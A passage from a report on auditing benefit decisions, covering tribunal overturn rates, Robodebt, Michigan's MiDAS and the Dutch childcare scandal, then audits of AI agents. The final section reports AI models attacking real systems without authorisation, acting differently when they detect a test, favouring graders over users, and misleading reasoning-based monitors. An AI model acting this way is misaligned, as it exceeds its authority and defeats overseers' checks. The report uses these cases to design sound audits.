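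Leighton and Bentley's figures do not include the results of reconsiderations or appeals against these decisions. The tribunal's overturn rate for Universal Credit, 45 per cent, covers every kind of dispute about the benefit. Two DWP bulletins provide better data, *ESA* (2025) for ESA and *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability.

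| | ESA claims begun October 2013 to September 2024 | First PIP decisions after an assessment, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims or decisions | about 3.6 million assessed | 3.6 million |
| Reconsiderations requested | 410,000 | 710,000 |
| Reconsiderations that changed the decision | 17% | 16% |
| Appeals | 100,000 completed | about 250,000 lodged |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals heard | 66% | 65% |
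| Overturned, as a share of all claims or decisions | about 2% | 3% |

The ESA column leaves out people who went straight to the tribunal after the 2020 ruling. Some of the PIP appeals are still undecided, so the 3 per cent may rise.

Tribunals received 46,000 social security appeals between April and June 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier, and had 129,000 open cases at the end of June. The average case took 37 weeks.

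### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Take 100,000 decisions, of which 10 per cent are wrong. Suppose claimants appeal 30 per cent of the wrong decisions and 3 per cent of the right ones. The tribunal then receives 3,000 wrong decisions and 2,700 right ones. It is good but not perfect, so it changes 90 per cent of the wrong decisions and 10 per cent of the right ones:

(2,700 + 270) ÷ 5,700 ≈ 52 per cent

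The overturn rate is more than five times the error rate because people with wrong decisions are ten times as likely to appeal. Dividing the 2,970 changed decisions by all 100,000 gives 3 per cent, far below the actual error rate of 10 per cent, because claimants never challenged 7,000 of the 10,000 wrong decisions.

The overturn rate can also move when the quality of the decisions hasn't changed. Each row below alters the first example:

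| Change to the example | Decisions that are wrong | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 52% |
| Claimants appeal only 1% of right decisions | 10% | 72% |
| The agency concedes a third of the appeals against wrong decisions before the hearing | 10% | 44% |
| Twice as many decisions are wrong, but claimants appeal only 13% of them | 20% | 52% |

Long waits might raise the overturn rate by discouraging people with weak cases from appealing. The rate will also rise if an agency stops conceding its obvious mistakes before a hearing. DWP conceded 37 per cent of appeals against first PIP decisions made in 2020/21, but only 17 per cent for decisions made in 2024/25. If the appeals it used to concede were strong ones, this change alone would have raised the overturn rate.

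Reforms can have a similar effect. Since April 2026, most new Universal Credit claimants with no work requirements have received an extra £217.26 a month instead of £429.80, according to a newsletter copied in *UK* (2026), a thread of benefits news on a patients' forum. People appealing to get into that group now have about half as much to gain, so fewer may appeal. DWP has also begun making longer PIP awards, and most new claimants aged 25 or over will have their first review after three years. Tribunals overturn 80 per cent of the review decisions they hear, compared with 65 per cent of first decisions, so fewer reviews could lower the overall PIP overturn rate even if officials decide cases as before.

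The tribunal statistics now include appeals that claimants withdraw on the day of the hearing among those cleared at a hearing. This presumably lowers the overturn rate, since it adds appeals that the claimants did not win.

Readjudicating a random sample of cases, including ones that claimants never appealed, would remove the effect of who chooses to appeal.

### What a changed decision implies about the first one

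The reason for an overturn can be more useful to an auditor than the overturn rate. Suppose Carl tells the tribunal that he can rarely bring himself to talk to strangers. The panel believes him, adds 6 points for the effects of his depression, and finds that he has limited capability for work. If the panel records new oral evidence as the reason, the DWP official may have made a reasonable decision based on the evidence in the file.

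But that doesn't show the assessment was sound. The contractor's assessor probably spoke to Carl too, and may have failed to ask about strangers or to write down his answer. Carl may also have been too embarrassed to mention it. A recording of the assessment would help an auditor work out which of these happened. As in the 1982 American study, hearing a claimant in person may also make a panel more sympathetic as well as better informed.

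When new documents are produced after the first decision, it is similarly unclear who should have obtained them. In 2019 DWP began contacting PIP claimants during reconsideration to ask for more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December. Other things may have changed that year, but the rise suggests that many first decisions were made without evidence that a phone call could have obtained. The share has since fallen to about a quarter.

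If the tribunal reaches a different conclusion from the same evidence, the official may have misread the file or misapplied the rules, or the case may be one on which careful people disagree. Carl needs 15 points, so a small difference of opinion about one activity can reverse the result. Having several officials readjudicate the case could help to show which explanation is right. If nearly all of them agree with the tribunal, the first decision was probably a mistake.

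DWP changes some decisions for reasons that have nothing to do with medical judgment. It can close a claim because the claimant missed an assessment or returned a form late. In early 2025, claimants asked it to reconsider only a few dozen ESA decisions of this kind, and it revised 71 per cent of them. These cases call for better reminders or more flexible deadlines rather than retraining for assessors.

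The appeals that DWP concedes deserve more attention than they get. In nearly all PIP cases, DWP has already reconsidered the decision before the appeal. Yet it conceded 19 per cent of appeals against first decisions and 45 per cent of those against reviews. New evidence may explain some of these concessions. In the rest, DWP missed a mistake at reconsideration that it admitted a few months later.

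### How the department and its critics read the figures

DWP's PIP bulletin lists among its main findings that tribunals overturned 3 per cent of first decisions. The 65 per cent tribunal overturn rate appears only in a later section. The lower figure is a fair answer to critics who treat the overturn rate as an error rate, but it leaves out decisions that DWP itself changed after a challenge. Adding those brings the total to roughly 7 per cent, or slightly less if some people won changes at two stages. Many claimants never challenge a refusal, so the true error rate could well be higher.

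The falling success rate of new PIP claims gives critics better evidence than the overturn rate does. According to the newsletter, it fell from 43 to 35 per cent in the year to January 2026, although no change in the rules would explain the fall. Claims may have become weaker, or officials stricter. The overturn rate for PIP rose by only one percentage point over a similar period, but this is little reassurance because appeals lag well behind decisions. The average appeal takes 37 weeks, after some weeks for reconsideration, so most hearings in spring 2026 concerned decisions from the middle of 2025 or earlier.

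In July 2026 the first comprehensive review of PIP, the Timms Review, found the benefit "not fit for purpose", according to a press release quoted in *UK*. This finding concerns the benefit as a whole, so it doesn't show how often officials misapply the existing rules. If officials applied a poor test accurately, they would have a high accuracy rate and the tribunal would overturn few of their decisions.

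### Federal court remands of Social Security denials

The federal courts that review Social Security decisions also see a small and unusual selection of cases. In *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, Gelbach and Marcus (2018) drew on their two-year study for the Administrative Conference and found that the courts remand close to half of the cases they receive, but that these remands make up only 2 to 3 per cent of all denials by the agency's judges.

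Several things besides the merits of a claim determine who gets to court. Some claimants give up during the long wait. Most lawyers earn more from agency hearings, which take less time than a court case. A refused claimant whose condition has worsened can apply again, but only by giving up any pending appeal. A district with few lawyers willing to go to court could therefore have few remands even if many of its decisions are bad.

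Federal judges may also see a claim differently from agency judges. An agency judge sees hundreds of claims a year, strong and weak, while a federal judge sees only those the agency denied, so a claim that looks borderline to the agency judge may look fairly strong to the federal judge. Agency judges also told Gelbach and Marcus that they learn which doctors to distrust but can't say so in a decision.

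Gelbach and Marcus still think that federal judges probably identify flawed decisions fairly accurately. Federal judges have more time and staff than agency judges, who spend about two and a half hours on each case. Each year the agency itself asks the courts to return about 15 per cent of the cases because its lawyers and the Appeals Council agree that the decisions break agency policy. The Council had already had a chance to correct every one of these decisions, so the cases, like DWP's concessions, are strong evidence that the earlier internal check failed.

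Remand rates differ between districts, perhaps because of the court, the hearing office or both. Gelbach and Marcus interviewed judges in an office with few remands and in a district with many. In the low-remand office, judges valued the court's decisions and circulated summaries of them twice a year. In the high-remand district, judges complained that the court didn't understand their work, and their offices had no organised way to learn from its rulings. Studying the rulings may have reduced remands, but judges may also think better of a court that usually agrees with them. The agency had told its judges not to consider district court decisions, to keep policy uniform, and a judge who obeyed could have decisions repeatedly remanded as a result.

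Comparing judges in the same office, whose cases mostly go to the same court, removes some of these differences. But the courts return only about six cases a year for each judge, and chance alone could easily produce anything from two to 11. The count also favours generous judges. If two judges each decide 500 claims, and one grants 80 per cent and the other 40 per cent, they issue 100 and 300 denials. If their denials are equally sound and 2 per cent come back, the generous judge gets two remands and the stricter one gets six.

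Gelbach and Marcus see more value in using remands to find recurring problems, such as an agency instruction that distorts decisions. They propose that courts collect and analyse data on remands for this purpose, much as the Appeals Council does with its error codes. The bias in who appeals matters less here, because a fault found in dozens of appealed cases is real even if its frequency in other cases is unknown.

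## Why checks failed in three automated benefit systems

In three automated benefit systems, a faulty rule did serious harm before anyone stopped it. Australian tribunal members rejected the Robodebt scheme's method of calculating benefit debts in hundreds of appeals, but the government kept using it for more than two years. Michigan accused unemployed people of fraud through a system called MiDAS. Dutch officials used a third system to help choose which parents to check for childcare benefit, and the tax office could then reclaim the full benefit over a small mistake.

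### Robodebt and averaged income

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpayments from people who had under-reported their earnings. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office had only totals from employers, often for a whole year. The software divided each total evenly among the fortnights. If the average was more than the person could earn while on full benefit, the software calculated an overpayment, and the Department of Human Services usually added a 10 per cent penalty.

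Take Ellen, an invented casual worker, and a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. She earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then claims the benefit for 13 fortnights with no earnings. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year:

average income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

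benefit at that income = $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

false debt = ($500 − $50) × 13 = $5,850

With the penalty, Ellen owes $6,435. The rule can also miss a real overpayment. If someone on the benefit all year hides a single payment of $1,300, the software averages it to only $50 a fortnight and calculates no debt.

Income averaging is reliable only when pay is steady. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, found that almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable pay, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

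Before Robodebt, the department seldom used averaging, and usually did so when the person agreed that it matched their real income. Staff manually checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt was to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, mostly without staff. These figures come from the overview of the Royal Commission's 2023 report, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length.

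Anyone who disputed the employer's figure had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department, so it could expect to average most people's income by default. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online system.

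The Prime Minister said in July 2023 that the government had raised a total of $1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 526,000 people (*Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

### Who knew that averaging was wrong

The department knew before the launch that averaging gave wrong answers. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure includes small differences, but it should have been enough to halt the project.

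Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in the same year that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In early 2015 the department said the law would have to change. Officials responded by removing the references to averaging from the proposal. The version sent to ministers for approval stated that the government would not change how it assessed income.

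The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017. He criticised the online system but concluded from the department's business rules that it raised accurate debts "based on the available information". In effect, this confirmed that the software followed those rules. He had seen the 2014 legal advice and newer, weaker advice defending averaging, but decided not to raise the question of legality in his report. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

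The Administrative Appeals Tribunal was more sceptical. Between 2016 and 2022 its members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the Australian judge Kyrou (2024). The 431 decisions are 79 per cent of the total, but that share is a poor estimate of how many debts were wrong, because people choose whether to appeal. If an average can't prove a debt, though, the debts of people who never appealed were also unproven where they rested on averaging alone.

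The department corrected each successful appellant's debt but otherwise continued as before. It did not challenge the adverse rulings at the tribunal's higher level, where decisions were usually public. In May 2018 one of its lawyers advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The first-level rulings were unpublished and the department did not mention them, so the next appellant would not know about them.

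In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked the firm to finalise it. In 2019 two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The government recalculated the first woman's debt to zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government conceded the second case, *Amato*, and on 19 November announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

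### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared people's claims with their employers' records. If the two conflicted, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the person had intentionally given false information. Someone who chose certain answers, or did not reply within ten days, received an automatic finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when they found work.

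Claimants in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, alleged that the software also spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would appear, as Ellen did, to have hidden a job.

The basic error was to treat a mismatch as evidence of intent to deceive, when a claimant may have misunderstood a form or an employer may have entered the wrong dates. Government Technology reported that appeal rulings and internal records also pointed to faults in data copied from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. Officials would neither confirm nor deny those faults.

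The agency demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

People could appeal a fraud finding within 30 days, but some learned of it only when the state took their money. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in August 2015, four months after claimants and a trade union sued it in federal court. It kept MiDAS but required staff to verify any finding of fraud. It settled the suit in early 2017 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017).

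The state then reviewed 22,427 old cases and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). This first batch was evidently not typical, because in a later batch of about 28,000, the agency had by May 2017 reversed 47.5 per cent of the cases it had reviewed that year (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)).

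The completed review covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) says the state reversed about 44,000 cases, all involving people who had not appealed. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) puts the share at 85 per cent instead. Both figures are right for different sets of cases:

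| How the agency found fraud | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

Cases involving staff had fewer errors, though those cases may also have been clearer. Even so, a 44 per cent error rate is far too high for accusations of fraud, and it suggests that adding a person was not much of a safeguard by itself.

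In September 2015 Grant Bauserman and others brought a class action in the state courts, claiming the agency had taken their money without due process. The state argued they had given notice of the claim too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit ran from when the agency seized the money, not from the fraud notice. In 2022 it ruled 4–3 that people could recover damages from the state for this kind of constitutional violation. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

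### Childcare benefit in the Netherlands

A department of the Dutch tax office pays parents childcare benefit in advance, based on an estimate, and settles the amount after the year ends. Parents must pay part of the childcare cost themselves. For years, the tax office held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to no benefit.

Suppose a year's care costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000, and the parent can prove paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. The tax office would reclaim the full €10,000. If it had paid benefit in proportion to the proven costs, the parent would have kept about €9,580 and repaid about €420. Small administrative mistakes, such as a missing signature, could also cost a parent the whole year's benefit.

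A risk model scored applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the reviewing official was not told why an application had scored high. The official therefore had to look for a problem without knowing whether there was any reason to expect one.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that the model had used applicants' citizenship, Dutch or non-Dutch, as a risk indicator. The tax office did not need this indicator, because foreign parents living lawfully in the country could qualify for the benefit. The authority found that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax office had kept records of about 1.4 million people's second nationalities when it should have deleted them.

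Selecting people this way can produce results that appear to justify the selection. Suppose there are 1,000 foreign parents and 1,000 Dutch parents, and 10 per cent of each group have made a mistake. If officials check 20 per cent of the foreign parents and 5 per cent of the Dutch ones, they will find about 20 mistakes among the foreign parents and five among the Dutch. An analyst who counts only the mistakes found will conclude that foreign parents are four times as risky.

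The tax office also had fraud teams that investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to large groups of their customers. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of more than 200 parents in one such case. That year Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the tax office, wrote a memo advising managers that the office had acted wrongly in the case and should compensate the parents. The managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

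The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for these cases, repeatedly endorsed the faulty rule, unlike the Australian tribunal. It reversed its position in October 2019, although the statute had not changed, and later acknowledged that it should have done so sooner. By then a persistent lawyer, two journalists and two members of parliament had brought the affair to public attention.

In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed the tax office and ministers, as well as the parliament that had passed such a harsh law and the judges who had upheld it. The government resigned the next month. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had asked for compensation, and the state had recognised about 40,000 of them as victims.

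### How the failures compare

An auditor who tested Robodebt for consistency would have given it an almost perfect score. The software would calculate Ellen's debt as $5,850 every time, and two people with the same records would always get the same result. The auditor would find none of the variation seen among judges or examiners. Copies of one AI model can share errors in a similar way. In the Netherlands, mostly humans applied the rule, and the court's endorsement gave them a reason to apply it uniformly.

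The Australian and Michigan systems also treated a missing reply as proof. An examiner who knows nothing about Carl's back has to send for his records, but these agencies could act because someone had not replied, even if the letter had gone to an old address or an abandoned account. People who had trouble replying were therefore more likely to end up with a debt. Dutch parents had to prove every payment, and the tax office often gave them and the courts incomplete files, so they could not tell which payment was in question.

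Each agency had a financial reason to treat a large number of recoveries as a success. The package that included Robodebt was expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. In Michigan, the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years (Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*). The Dutch government expected its extra fraud checks to pay for themselves. As with the savings estimates for Social Security's pre-effectuation reviews, a false debt counted as money saved until somebody successfully challenged it. The Royal Commission put Robodebt's savings at $406 million and its costs at $971 million.

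### What sampling could have detected

A small random sample would have revealed MiDAS's errors within weeks. Suppose an auditor had drawn 20 fraud findings at random in the first month and looked for evidence of intent in each. If 70 per cent of all findings were wrong, the chance of finding five or fewer wrong ones would be less than one in 10,000. But the auditor would have had to contact claimants and employers. A reviewer who checked only whether the software had followed its logic might have passed all 20.

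The result of an audit of Robodebt would also have depended on which standard the reviewers used. Reviewers who checked debts against payslips would have found false debts almost immediately, while those who checked them against the business rules would have reported high accuracy. But the department already had its 2014 comparison, so a larger sample seems unlikely to have changed anyone's mind.

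Dutch reviewers faced a harder problem because, before October 2019, reclaiming €10,000 over a €500 shortfall was correct under the law as the highest court read it. An honest review would have recorded no error. A sample could still have shown how harsh the rule was if reviewers had noted each parent's shortfall beside the amount reclaimed, but someone with authority would then have had to judge the pattern intolerable.

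Reviewing individual files would not have revealed that the model used nationality either. An auditor could find this in an afternoon, without statistics, by reading the list of the model's inputs. Measuring the effect of nationality would require checking some parents at random, regardless of their scores.

Establishing that averaging was unlawful required legal review. In Australia, government lawyers, tribunal members and an outside firm all identified the problem before the Solicitor-General did, but the people who received their advice could leave it in draft or confine it to one case. Palmen's memo had likewise warned the Dutch tax office. Neither country had an official with both the power to stop the system and a duty to respond to the warning.

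### Compensation, accountability and reform

Michigan refunded $20.8 million after its review, in addition to the later Bauserman settlement. A state law passed in December 2017 reduced the penalties for fraud.

The Netherlands promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each, and more to those with greater losses. Assessing those further losses has been very slow, and many parents were still waiting in 2025. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax office €2.75 million over its use of nationality, but prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges. Parliament changed the law in 2020 to allow for hardship and proportionate recovery. In 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry warned in *Blind to People and the Law* that a similar scandal could still happen. Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensation in December 2024.

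Australia agreed in 2020 to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel $1.751 billion in debts. It also settled a class action for $112 million. Lawyers reopened that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 a judge approved another $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)). The government planned to pay the money before the end of 2026, tax-free and without counting it as income in benefit tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

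Individuals have faced limited accountability. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people and reported in March 2026 that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says Mark Withnell intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 and Serena Wilson did the same to the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC referred neither for prosecution because some key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

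The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. The government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle (Australian Government, *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Publishing the averaging rule in 2015 would probably have done more good than any number of accuracy checks, because anyone who has had irregular work would see the flaw.

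The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. It must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions, its president must report systemic problems to ministers, and it can compel a department to attend a hearing. Kyrou believes a tribunal with these duties and powers would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017.

The reforms still depend on departments considering what a ruling means for their other decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies and found that only two had an agency-wide plan for learning from tribunal cases. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, was not one of the two. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the government recalculated debts affected by income apportionment, another method of spreading earnings across fortnights.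 Two months later the Department of Social Services announced it would review those debts using its own interpretation of the law rather than the tribunal's.

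## Auditing the decisions of AI agents

The government could have published Robodebt's averaging rule in one sentence, but it could not do the same for the way an AI agent makes decisions. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes or recommends decisions with little human involvement. Agents built on language models follow written instructions, but how they apply those instructions depends on training, and nobody can yet read the results of that training as a list of rules. An agency that lets an AI agent decide claims will therefore learn about the agent's errors mainly by checking its decisions.

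### What carries over from disability review

Most of the method applies unchanged to an AI agent. A random sample measures the agent's accuracy the same way it measures a state agency's, with the same sample-size formula. An examiner can readjudicate a file without knowing what the agent decided. The agency still needs separate error rates for grants and denials, reviewers who don't answer to the managers they are checking, and someone with a duty to act on what the reviewers find.

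Accuracy is much easier to measure if one version of one AI agent decides every claim. Reviewing about 73 files would measure the agent's accuracy to within 5 percentage points, whereas measuring every state examiner's accuracy that precisely would have taken about 500,000 reviews a year.

Having a single decider is also the main danger. If one examiner treats a normal scan as proof that pain is mild, other examiners may not, but copies of the same agent probably all will. Similarly, the Veterans Benefits Administration's software left required information out of nearly all of its 8,100 automated grants to survivors. Random selection keeps the margin of error valid even when errors share a cause, but that margin applies only to decisions the agent has already made, and a new kind of hospital form could later cause errors in every copy at once.

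Copies also give an auditor no spread of grant rates to study, because they will mostly agree whether they are right or wrong.

### Rerunning a case with one fact changed

An auditor can give an AI agent the same claimant's file again with only the claimant's sex changed, or with the doctor's letter removed, and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can do this with a judge, who would remember the case. Comparing decisions on files that differ only in the claimant's sex could reveal a bias against women that a second examiner might miss because they share it.

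Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a similar method in September 2026. Its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet. Investigators edited the evidence in the recorded work and restarted the models partway through. When they added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

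Anthropic had at first accepted the models' written reasoning as a guide to what they believed, and later said it should not have made such strong claims. An auditor of benefit decisions should be similarly careful with an agent's stated reasons. If the agent writes that it gave Carl's doctor's letter great weight, but reaches the same result in every rerun without the letter, the explanation is doubtful. (The letter might still matter in a closer case.)

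Rerunning a task once is rarely enough to audit an AI agent, because the agent can act differently each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute. If that was its true rate, an auditor who ran the exercise only five times would have had a 31 per cent chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

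Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. In an experiment on agentic misalignment, Anthropic told Claude to assess, before acting, whether its situation was a test or real. Claude misbehaved less when it wrote that it was being tested. The audit should therefore measure accuracy on live decisions and draw the sample only after the agent has made them.

Reruns need a control for the same reason. The 1982 study of Social Security judges lacked one, but an auditor can easily create one for an agent by rerunning unaltered files. Suppose the auditor reruns 1,000 of them and 30 results change. If about half change in each direction, the changes look like ordinary variation. If 25 change from grant to denial and five from denial to grant, something about the reruns is making the agent stricter, since chance would produce a split that lopsided only about three times in 10,000.

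### An audit for 100,000 claims a month

Suppose a benefits agency uses an agent that decides 100,000 claims a month, granting 70,000 and denying 30,000. The audit could look like this:

| Part | Monthly size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Log | All 100,000 decisions | Lets reviewers find, reread and rerun any case |
| Random core | 500 grants and 500 denials | Measures both error rates |
| Contact with claimants | 50 people from the random core | Finds evidence that never reached the file |
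| Targeted part | 500 decisions | Finds and corrects suspected errors |
| Reruns | 5,000 files | Tests the effect of single facts |
| AI review | All 100,000 decisions | Searches for rare errors |

The sizes are a starting point. The mix of random and targeted review follows the Administrative Conference's 2021 recommendation.

For each claim, the log should hold the file exactly as the agent received it, the agent's version and instructions, every search and other action it took, the result, and any change staff made. The log must also cover every claim, because a decision missing from it cannot be selected for audit. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking filters and the logging for conversations on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. The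 benefits agency could catch a gap like that by comparing the number of decisions in the log with the number of letters and payments it sent.

Reviewers in the random core should decide each claim before they see the agent's result or reasons. They can then read the agent's decision and record separately whether the evidence could reasonably support it and whether the reasoning is sound. This gives the agency separate error rates under the fresh-decision and deferential standards. Two people should independently review perhaps 100 of the files, since a disagreement between reviewer and agent is weak evidence that the agent is wrong if reviewers disagree with each other just as often.

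Suppose reviewers find 20 wrongful grants among the 500 grants and 30 wrongful denials among the 500 denials, or 4 and 6 per cent. The estimated number of errors for the month is:

(0.04 × 70,000) + (0.06 × 30,000) = 2,800 + 1,800 = 4,600

That is 4.6 per cent of all decisions, with a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. The margins are wider for the separate rates, at about 1.7 points for grants and 2.1 for denials. If each review costs $168, the average for federal reviews of disability grants, the random core costs $168,000 a month, or $1.68 for each decision the agent makes. Simpler claims should cost less to review.

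The targeted part of the audit can cover large payments, complaints, cases where the agent gives a different answer when rerun, and medical forms that match those of other claimants. Its results don't belong in the accuracy rate, because reviewers need to be free to look for problems without making the programme look worse. Reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals lacked that freedom.

Once the agency has found the cause of an error, it can correct the instructions for every copy of the agent at once, which is much quicker than retraining a thousand judges. Staff can also use the log to find and reopen earlier claims with the same fault. But if developers train the agent on reviewers' findings, it may learn to please reviewers, as Goodhart's law would predict. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, which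 rewards a model for output that scores well. As that training went on, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's request. The agency should keep the random core's results out of training, or at least use different reviewers for training and for the random core.

### Errors too rare for the random core

Some errors are rare but serious, such as an agent inventing a medical finding or paying a stranger. The usual margin of error breaks down when reviewers find none. If a fraction p of decisions contain such an error, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen files is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate still reasonably consistent with a clean sample:

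p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If reviewers find no invented finding in 500 denials, the true rate could still be 0.6 per cent, or 180 denials a month.

The same formula gives the number of reviews needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a rare error at least once. For an error in one decision out of 10,000, it is 3 ÷ 0.0001, or about 30,000 reviews. The agent would make about ten such errors a month, and a random core of 1,000 files would have only a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. Reviewing 30,000 files at $168 each would cost about $5 million. If reviewers notice the error only 70 per cent of the time, they would need to review about 43,000 files.

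Finding one error in 30,000 files doesn't give a precise estimate of the error rate either, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 1.2 million to one in 5,400.

### AI reviewers and their mistakes

A second AI system can read all 100,000 decisions, but the share it flags isn't the error rate. An AI reviewer has two measures of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions it flags, and its specificity is the share of right decisions it passes. Suppose it flags 8 per cent of decisions, with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.95. Because it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the right decisions, most of its flags are false alarms. The correction is:

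true error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 4.6 per cent

So the agent made about 4,600 errors. The reviewer caught about 3,200 of them and wrongly flagged about 4,800 sound decisions.

This estimate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 0.96, the same 8 per cent of flags would imply an error rate of 6.1 per cent, and at 0.94 it would imply 3.1 per cent. To measure specificity to within one percentage point, people must review about 1,800 correct decisions, so the agency still needs substantial human review. It must also measure sensitivity and specificity again when either AI system changes.

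High agreement with human reviewers can also be misleading. If 4.6 per cent of decisions are wrong, a reviewer that passes every decision will agree with human reviewers 95 per cent of the time without finding any errors. The AI reviewer in the example would find most of the errors but agree only about 94 per cent of the time. An agency buying such a tool should ask for its sensitivity and specificity, with separate figures for grants and denials.

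Published comparisons of AI and human judgments are fairly encouraging for tasks with detailed criteria. In 2025 OpenAI tested the AI grader for HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, and found that it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. That shows the grader could apply existing criteria, which is easier than working out how long a claimant can stand.

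The evidence on shared errors is more worrying. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. If an agent and its reviewer both misread handwritten letters, the reviewer will pass the resulting denials, and its sensitivity for that error could be close to zero.

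An agent's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested newer AI monitors on its cybersecurity incidents. The ones that read models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because that reasoning convinced them that the targets were simulated. The company's live blocking monitors, however, reliably caught such behaviour. An AI reviewer of claims should therefore read the file before the agent's explanation, as a human reviewer would.

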